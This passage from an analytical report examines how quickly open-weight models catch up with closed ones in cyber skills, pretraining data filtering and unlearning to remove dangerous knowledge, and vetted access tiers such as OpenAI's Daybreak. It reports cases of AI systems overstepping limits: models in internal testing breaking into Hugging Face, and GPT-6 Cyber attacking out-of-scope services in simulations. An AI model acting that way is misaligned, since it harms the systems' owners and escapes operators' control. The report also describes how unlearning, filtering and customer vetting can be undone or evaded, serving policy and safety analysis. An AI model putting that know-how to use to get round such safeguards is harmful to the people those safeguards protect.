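| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days when its weights came out |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo, general index | 175 days when its weights came out |

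These numbers measure slightly different things. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the level was 93 days old, because no better open-weight model had come out. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then drops. Defenders should therefore plan around the figure at release, since that is when attackers get the skill.

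Epoch averages the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May, and its test for catching up is generous. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

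Even six months may be too short. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often rent the open-weight model from another company, which may run it badly.

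Closed developers can also hold back a finished model, so a skill may exist inside a company for months before anyone starts timing its spread. OpenAI, for example, announced its worries about GPT-6 Astra almost four weeks before releasing it.

### Why the cyber figures vary

AISI's tests are the most relevant to a dangerous skill. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, in areas such as finding flaws in software and reverse-engineering it. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind the best closed models.

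AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier even when it was new. So DeepSeek's lag on this network was longer than AISI's headline range. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long project.

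An average score can also hide the part of a skill that matters most. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that OpenAI also used on GPT-6 Astra. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

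GLM-5.3 followed in August, and its lag depends almost entirely on the test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own results. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so there was no lag. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, and in a six-hour test of attack development it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Epoch's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. This may be why Epoch's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag is as long as six to seven months.

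It is hard to say whether the lag is growing. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's general figure rose slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation, but it doesn't explain where the nine-month figure comes from. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is a reason for caution about the prediction, although a single release doesn't refute it.

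### Why the lag is shorter than the calculation

The calculated wait was years long because the hypothetical actor had a hundredth of the leader's budget and had to train its own model. The companies behind the leading open-weight models have much more money than that actor. A company with a third of the leader's budget would wait one year at *g* = 3 and about seven months at *g* = 6.

Even this is longer than most of the measured lags, so the followers must be saving money in other ways. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index, well inside the margin of error. To explain this alone, costs would have had to fall more than a hundredfold a year, and no rate in the historical record is close to that. However, Epoch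 labels its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and this is only one pair of models.

A company that follows has several advantages over the one that went first. It already knows the skill is achievable, so it doesn't have to spend money finding out. It can read whatever the leaders and other followers have published, hire people who have done the work, and perhaps train on the leader's outputs. It may not need a new base model either. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines what a model has learned. In the two months or so that this took, the ExploitBench score rose from the 24% that AISI and CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, though the testers may have used different set-ups.

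Once a company publishes its model, nobody else has to pay to train it. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model leaves this out, since it assumes that actors can use only the AI models they have trained themselves. The actor with $10 million only has to wait for one well-funded company to catch up and publish, rather than for costs to fall a hundredfold, and after that it pays only to run the model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

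Running the largest open-weight models still takes expensive hardware, but this obstacle is also temporary. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A user with such a card can run these models without renting computers from a cloud company.

The short lag therefore lasts only as long as capable companies keep publishing their weights, and some have become more hesitant. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through an API. Z.ai at first restricted GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by mid-October Epoch ranked it as the top open-weight model for cyber skills. If every company near the frontier kept its weights private, a small actor without a stolen copy might have to wait years again,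 but a single company that kept publishing would be enough to keep the wait at months.

### From a lag to a date

A developer can use these figures to estimate when a particular skill will become freely available. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September 2026. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applied to its cyber skills, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early January and early April 2027. This is more an illustration than a forecast, because AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps closed models made in April 2026, and Astra came after those jumps.

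For many harms, the date to estimate is when an open-weight model can first remove the obstacle in some actor's way, which can be well before it matches the frontier. GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox for $1,000 a release while it still trailed the best closed models at building exploits. Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without help, once someone had given it a way in and told it to start.

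So the same model can give different dates for different targets. For a clinic with old software and nobody watching its network, the skill to worry about may already have been free to download in the summer of 2026. A bank with a well-defended network probably had longer, and its security team should estimate how much longer from tests on hardened targets, not from general indexes.

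## Leaving a skill out of the model during training

A free model with the same skill may be only months away, but until then a developer has to keep the skill from its own customers. The most direct way is to sell a model that never learned it. Such a model can't explain how to make a virus more infectious, however cleverly a customer words the question.

Leaving a skill out of a model is different from training the model to refuse to use it. Suppose one developer trains a chatbot on the whole virology literature and then teaches it to refuse questions about growing a dangerous virus, while another developer leaves that literature out. If both chatbots gave the same refusal, customers would see no difference, but someone who held the weights would. Fine-tuning can restore a skill that a model only declines to use, often quickly, because what the model learned is still in its weights, whereas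 someone would have to teach the other model the missing skill.

### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. A developer can remove some of those documents beforehand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology related to weapons:

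1. **List the warning words.** A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A blog post about the project, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, puts the list at about 6,000 terms.
2. **Search every document for them.** Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in. This cheap search cleared about 92% of the pretraining collection.
3. **Check the rest.** A small classifier reads each remaining document. It might keep a news story about a flu outbreak but reject a paper on how a virus adapts to a new host.
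4. **Train the model from scratch** on what is left.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the third step and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8.4% of the pretraining collection.

The researchers tested the models on harmless exam questions about subjects close to bioweapons. Anyone could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

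The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

Filtering doesn't always work this well. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering preserved useful skills and cut accuracy on a test of harmful skills by 33% relative to random guessing, so some of the harmful skill evidently remained.

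Dangerous material can appear in an otherwise harmless document, and a model can learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. If an article on the war in Syria mentions a disease spread by sand flies, their method hides the words about the disease and keeps the rest.

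The researchers used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered individual medical tokens out of the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on medical exam questions.

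### Removing the skill afterwards

A developer that finds a dangerous skill in a finished model can try unlearning instead of repeating pretraining. It collects some text on the unwanted subject and some on other subjects, then trains the model further so that it processes the unwanted text badly and everything else as before. A well-known method called RMU does this by pushing the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever it processes the unwanted text.

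Unlearning tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to "spurious suppressors", which block the knowledge, and offers a method that it claims holds up better against retraining. Developers should want independent tests of that claim before relying on it, because earlier methods have failed so often.

The hidden knowledge can even come back by accident. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on apparently harmless, unrelated text can restore it. O'Brien's team found that circuit breaking, a related technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia-style text. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after such fine-tuning.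 A law firm that fine-tuned a model on its contracts after unlearning might therefore restore a dangerous skill without meaning to.

### Confining the skill to a part that can be deleted

In ordinary training, every document adjusts weights throughout the network, so knowledge of biology ends up mixed with everything else. Knowledge localization tries to keep it in one place. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Their method works like this:

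1. Reserve a small part of each layer of the network for biology.
2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, adjust only the reserved part.
3. When it trains on an article that is clearly about something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, train the whole network normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

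For any given level of general knowledge, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did. It needed 5 to 6% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

The main advantage of localization is that it tolerates mistakes in labelling. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, training on unlabelled biology articles mostly changes that part too. The researchers measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

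They also measured how much biology text it took to bring each Wikipedia model back to the level of an ordinary one:

| How the researchers had removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Localization | 92 million tokens |

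In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields many versions of the model. These versions closely matched the results of models trained separately on filtered data.

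### How well the results have held up

The advantage of filtering over unlearning has held up well, as has the finding that filtering removes more of a skill as models grow. Rathi and Radford saw this trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues saw it up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which it can get from any text, while a larger one also learns details that appear only in specialist documents. But 5 billion parameters is still small, and Roland and colleagues have not checked whether the trend continues in frontier models.

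Commercial developers have published little that would settle this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't say how much data they filtered. It also cites a finding that one filter was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal information, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training.

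The claim that filtered models resist tampering looks weaker than it did in 2025. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost performance of the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79 in computing. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Filtering may be ten times as durable as unlearning, which can be undone for a few dollars, but almost anyone could still afford to reverse it.

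This estimate assumes that the person already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text could be the real obstacle, since the set that included the biology text and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Both teams may be right about their own cases. Protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so withholding them from one model achieves little by itself. Filtering should last longer where the missing knowledge is scattered, unpublished or hard for a non-expert to recognise.

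An average can also hide a failure. In the largest protein model, filtering noticeably worsened predictions about mutations in viral proteins overall, but most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Performance barely changed for the family that includes influenza, so a developer worried about pandemic flu could have looked at the average and wrongly concluded that the filter had worked.

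### Biology

Of the three dangerous skills, specialist biology suits filtering best, because much of it consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

The experiments show that filtering can keep a small model from learning facts related to bioweapons, as measured by exam questions, but not that it would stop a frontier model from helping someone with laboratory work. That help might depend on reasoning about why an experiment failed, which a model could learn from harmless biology.

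A filtered model can also use facts that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it themselves. This is reassuring when the passage answers the question outright, but less so when a novice needs a capable model to explain the passage and apply it.

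### Programming and AI research

No experiment described here has produced a model that programs well but can't write exploits. The closest is the cybersecurity module built by Roland and colleagues. They trained it on research papers and tested how well the model predicted the text of similar papers, which is very different from breaking into a computer. Their success with Lisp shows that a developer can separate out one rare programming language, but a company selling a coding assistant can't do the same with the languages its customers use.

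Fixing a flaw like the one in the photograph program described earlier takes the same understanding of computer memory as exploiting it. A developer could therefore delete every hacking tutorial from the training data and still produce a model that could work out the attack from ordinary debugging lessons. Nobody knows how often this would happen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit skills so closely tied to useful ones, and whether dangerous skills can emerge from harmless data.

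Filtering documents also doesn't stop a model from learning skills through practice in post-training, which is apparently how GLM-5.3 learned to write exploits. A developer could leave attack exercises out of post-training, and that seems worth doing, but practice at finding and fixing bugs would probably still improve some of the same abilities.

The case for filtering out AI research skill is weaker still, because none of these experiments tested it. The skill combines programming, mathematics and experimental design, all of which customers want for other work. A developer could remove machine learning papers from the training data, but a customer could paste one into the conversation. Selling a model with this skill also makes filtering out other skills less effective, because a customer could use the model to restore skills that another developer had removed from an open-weight model.

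### What it costs

The computing is cheap. The 0.83% that O'Brien's team used for their classifier would come to about $8 million on a $1 billion training run. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the classifier's work depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained. Localization, at 5%, would cost about $50 million.

A bigger concern is that filtering also discards harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that when the *Deep Ignorance* filter was set to catch 98% of documents containing the targeted biology, only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. The model did no worse on general tests, but these may miss a loss in a specialist field. Rathi and Radford found that removing medicine from the training data slightly reduced performance in biology and had no effect on more distant subjects.

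They also checked whether removing knowledge makes a model harder to control, since a model might need to recognise a dangerous question to refuse it. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, but did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

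Leaving out programming would have the highest commercial cost. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses programming as its example of a skill whose restriction can hinder a developer's business.

Legitimate specialists lose whatever the filter removes. A vaccine laboratory would need a version of the model that includes virology, and with ordinary filtering the developer would have to pay for a second training run. Roland and colleagues used their modular method to produce five versions for a fifth of what filtering would have cost, but they haven't tested how well the separation survives post-training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for hosted models, in which the provider sells everyone the filtered model and lets trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge.

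The developer also has to choose what to filter before training, when nobody can test which skills the model will have. If the filter misses a dangerous subject, or removes one that hospitals need, correcting the mistake properly requires pretraining the model again.

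## Deciding who gets which version

Nobody has shown how to train exploit-writing out of a good coding model, so a developer that sells such a model is probably selling the dangerous skill too. The developer can still choose which customers get to use that skill.

### Structured access

This is a form of structured access, Shevlane's term for letting people use a model without handing it over. He compares it to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. Companies that make DNA to order already work this way. The customer receives the DNA but never touches the machine that makes it, and the company can screen the order first.

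The approach needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. Turning customers away is easier to reverse and doesn't affect the other customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers prevents most of this. The developer can still offer fine-tuning if it runs the training itself and checks the proposed changes.

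OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 mostly depended on what the model was used for. OpenAI classed extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. Such rules work when the purpose is clear from the request, but they work badly for hacking, because a hospital's security team and a criminal gang may ask for the same exploit. The access programmes of 2026 therefore put more weight on who the customer is.

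### From internal use to general sale

The most restrictive choice is to keep the model inside the company and give outsiders only its results. DeepMind did this at first with AlphaFold 2, when it gave biologists the model's predictions about the coronavirus but not the model itself. A developer can do the same with a hacking model by using it to find flaws in widely used software and reporting them to the makers. This makes the software safer for everyone without giving any customer the skill. However, the developer chooses which software to examine, so a hospital that runs its own unusual system may get no help. Keeping a model internal also doesn't prevent it from doing harm on its own, as when models still in internal testing broke into Hugging Face.

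The next choice is to share the model with only a few named partners. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to a handpicked group of technology and security firms. A developer with so few partners can get to know each of them, but nobody else can use the model, even for harmless work.

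Anthropic's later models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, avoid much of that problem. They are the same model with different safeguards, so ordinary customers can use most of its abilities through Fable. Anthropic's Glasswing programme also gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The drawback is that the public version still contains the dangerous skill, and only refusals and classifiers keep customers from using it.

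OpenAI took a similar approach when it reserved GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It said customers in Daybreak Blue, part of its access programme for security professionals, would get them later.

That programme has grown in stages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI launched it in February as Trusted Access for Cyber, then added levels of verification in April and reserved a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest level. OpenAI gave the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, first to people who defend critical infrastructure. In August it divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into Blue for ordinary defensive work and Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. These were the levels that OpenAI listed in late November:

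| Level | Who can get it | Models that refuse fewer cyber requests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | None | All reduced refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, organisations and governments | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, and all Cyber models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
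| Red with separate approval | Selected Red customers | All of these and GPT-6 Cyber | Some high-risk requests |

There is one exception: a Blue user whose employer has Red approval can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained to find and exploit flaws, is the most restricted model on the list. OpenAI announced it on 5 November 2026 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Early users included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to IBTimes Australia. Even these customers face limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure or essential services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports that OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers. All of those customers can already use the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI is thus using the levels partly to delay the spread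 of each new skill, and partly to exclude people who should never have it.

Blue access does little to unlock advanced security requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of such requests, which include ways to get past a login or gain extra privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still declines most of these requests, so OpenAI had to train the Cyber version to decline fewer. Because the test covers only advanced requests, it is a poor guide to how well Blue works for code review and incident response, its intended uses.

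The least restrictive ways to offer a hosted model are to give it to everyone for free or to sell it to anyone who pays. Payment is a weak check, since a criminal can use a stolen card, but it gives the provider an account it can monitor and close. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so two paying customers can get different answers to the same question. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control.

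### How OpenAI vets a customer

A freelance security researcher who wants Daybreak Blue has to go through several checks, which OpenAI and its other help pages describe:

1. **Eligibility.** She must be at least 18, have a suitable paid plan, and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme.
2. **Account security.** She registers a physical security key, a small device that she needs in order to sign in. Nobody can copy the secret stored on it, so a passkey saved on her phone doesn't qualify.
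3. **Identity.** She proves who she is.
4. **Purpose.** OpenAI considers what she wants to do, how risky it is, and whether she could strengthen security more widely.
5. **Promises.** She agrees to work only on systems that she owns or has permission to test.
6. **Activation.** In OpenAI's coding app, she switches on the reduced refusals when she needs them. Her other work stays under the standard safeguards.

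An approved user who switches off the required security settings can lose access. To regain it, the user has to verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI doesn't promise to approve them. When OpenAI tightened the rules in 2026, it gave existing individual users until 1 October to add a hardware key and meet the other security requirements.

A company applies through an administrator instead, and OpenAI may ask about its security skills and planned work. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue and requires a separate approval for Red. Once approved, the company decides which employees get access. It knows its staff better than OpenAI does and can dismiss someone who abuses the tool. But OpenAI may never check the individual employee, even though Red gives her far more than the freelancer can get.

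OpenAI also has a partner programme for organisations that can't or don't want to use the models themselves. The partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to it-daily. OpenAI says that in the programme's managed services, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome. A small clinic could hire a partner to look for flaws in its network and help fix them, without anyone at the clinic gaining access to the model. The clinic would have to pay for a consultant, but the arrangement is close to the way society handles dangerous human skills, because the clinic buys the work of an expert who answers to someone else.

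### How vetting fails

Vetting is better at establishing who people are than what they intend. Even with an accurate procedure, most of the people rejected will be honest, because nearly all applicants are. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 of them plan to commit crimes. If the procedure rejects 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else, it will refuse 18 criminals and 499 honest applicants, and approve the other two criminals. A stricter procedure might catch those two, but it would probably refuse many more honest people.

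Criminals can also take over an honest customer's account. A hardware key makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't help if an intruder controls the customer's computer after she has signed in. Software that uses the API identifies itself with a string of text, and anyone who obtains that string can use it. Presumably for this reason, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from networks OpenAI has approved, according to IBTimes Australia.

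A customer might also sell her access. OpenAI forbids her to resell it, pass on other people's requests or build it into a product for outsiders. These rules make it easier for OpenAI to close her account once it notices a violation, but they don't prevent her from typing in a stranger's questions. Organised reseller networks can do this on a larger scale.

A dishonest employee is harder to spot because she already has a good reason to ask for exploits. If a penetration tester at an approved firm attacks a former employer in the evening, her requests may look just like her day's work, and she can claim the target is a client. OpenAI could ask for the client's written permission, but she could forge it, and honest testers would lose time on every job.

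Even when the user is honest, the model may go further than she asked. OpenAI tested this with a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a service outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did. However, The Vanguard USA reports that the model's training included a simulation of the same incident, so it may behave less well in situations it wasn't trained on.

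The verification procedure can fail. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an approved user writes that he lost access in July 2026 only because his account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. He says he then got stuck when he tried to verify his identity again, and support staff told him they couldn't override the result. Others describe similar trouble in *Trusted Access cyber verification error*. Forum complaints can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI has admitted to one error in its verification process. It corrected the error, removed access from the affected Blue users, and told them to reapply. This suggests that the process had wrongly let some people in, although OpenAI doesn't say so. The honest users affected lost a tool they may have relied on.

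### Could the same be done for AI research?

OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to any developer, so it doesn't reserve AI research skill for vetted customers. Daybreak changes only how the model handles cybersecurity. Other providers may limit the skill through agreements that outsiders can't see.

Providers forbid some uses by contract. In 2025, OpenAI's terms banned customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms banned them from using its service to train competing models. These clauses mainly protect the seller's business. They might cover a start-up that sells a harmless chatbot but miss a criminal who trains an open-weight model to write exploits for his own use, since he isn't obviously competing with the provider. The bans are also hard to enforce, because the provider has to notice the violation and work out who is behind it, and the customer already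 has the outputs by the time it closes the account.

Vetting would be harder for AI research than for hacking. A penetration tester needs permission from whoever owns the system, so a vetter can ask about that permission. Someone who trains a model usually uses her own data and computers and needs nobody's permission. Many more people would also have to apply, including students and companies that want to adapt a model to their own documents.

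A provider could check the project instead of the person. If it ran the fine-tuning on its own computers, as Shevlane suggests, it could reject training examples that contained working exploits. This would achieve little if customers could get the same model to write a training program and then run it elsewhere, so the provider would have to restrict that help too, and ordinary customers would notice the restriction.

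Restricting only the most capable research agents might be more practical. Few customers need a system that can run a whole AI research project alone, so a provider could ask each of them to describe the project and accept supervision. But the obvious applicants are rival AI companies, which a provider has a commercial reason to refuse whether or not they are dangerous. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a refusal was motivated by caution or self-interest.

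### The complaint of excluded defenders

The direct cost of vetting is probably small. If each of 10,000 applications took an hour to review, five or six full-time staff could handle them in a year. The provider also loses some sales, but it can still sell the standard version to the applicants it turns down. Vetting burdens defenders more, because they have to wait for approval or do without the version they applied for.

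Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. The complaints continued after the new levels came in. According to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, some security researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

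They have a good case when their work involves exploits. A freelance penetration tester can't apply for Red, because OpenAI offers it only to businesses. If Blue still refuses nearly all her advanced requests, a free model such as GLM-5.3 may be more useful to her, even if it is less capable. The complaint is weaker from someone who reviews code or investigates break-ins, because she can use GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals and seldom needs a new exploit.

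Defenders can download the same open-weight models as criminals, so restrictions on hosted models don't by themselves leave defenders with worse tools. But the restrictions do take away their chance to have better ones. If OpenAI gave Astra's full cyber skills to every customer, the freelancer would gain, but so would the criminals, who need only one unrepaired flaw.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. It is responding by widening access in stages while defenders still have a head start. OpenAI argues that attackers will soon use AI at much greater speed and scale, and that trusted defenders should have the best models first. It checks users because, it says, models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour. It has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access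 for government agencies and providers of essential services that can't afford it. It is also paying for the computing needed to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

This answer is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI moving quickly. In late November, almost three months after Astra went on sale, individual Blue users were still using it with the standard safeguards. If an open-weight model catches up in four to seven months, as AISI's figures would imply, these defenders will have spent much of their head start waiting. Security Boulevard reports that Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that skills like those of Mythos Preview would leak or appear in open-source models within weeks. The measured lags suggest that she was too pessimistic, but also that a three-month delay could still do harm.

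Subsidies don't help people in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak either. The maintainer of a widely used open-source program may live in one of them. She can still receive reports of flaws OpenAI finds, but she can't decide what the model examines or use it to test her own fixes. Her users in richer countries are less safe as a result.

### Who should decide

These decisions give AI companies a lot of power. A security firm with early access to GPT-6 Cyber can offer its clients something that a competitor without access can't. The provider may also favour large customers or refuse people for reasons that have little to do with safety, as with the forum user who says he lost access over his subscription.

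Shevlane anticipated this objection and argues that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others use it. A resident whose town suffers from AI-written scams doesn't gain control over the scammers by downloading the same model. He also doubts that free access would mostly help the weak. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. A provider might protect people by refusing to serve a government that wants AI for political repression.

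This is a good argument for some control over access, but not for letting the seller decide who gets it. Shevlane thinks governments or independent bodies could set the standards and leave developers to apply them, much as the law sets a minimum age for buying alcohol and shops check it. He also suggests a central organisation that would host models from many developers and apply the same rules to all of them. In Daybreak, by contrast, OpenAI both sets the criteria and judges the applications, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company would be a modest improvement. It would mostly help honest applicants who were wrongly refused, as some will be under any vetting procedure.

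## Monitoring use and refusing requests

Most customers never apply for special access, so the provider relies on refusals and monitoring to keep them from using the standard model's dangerous skills.

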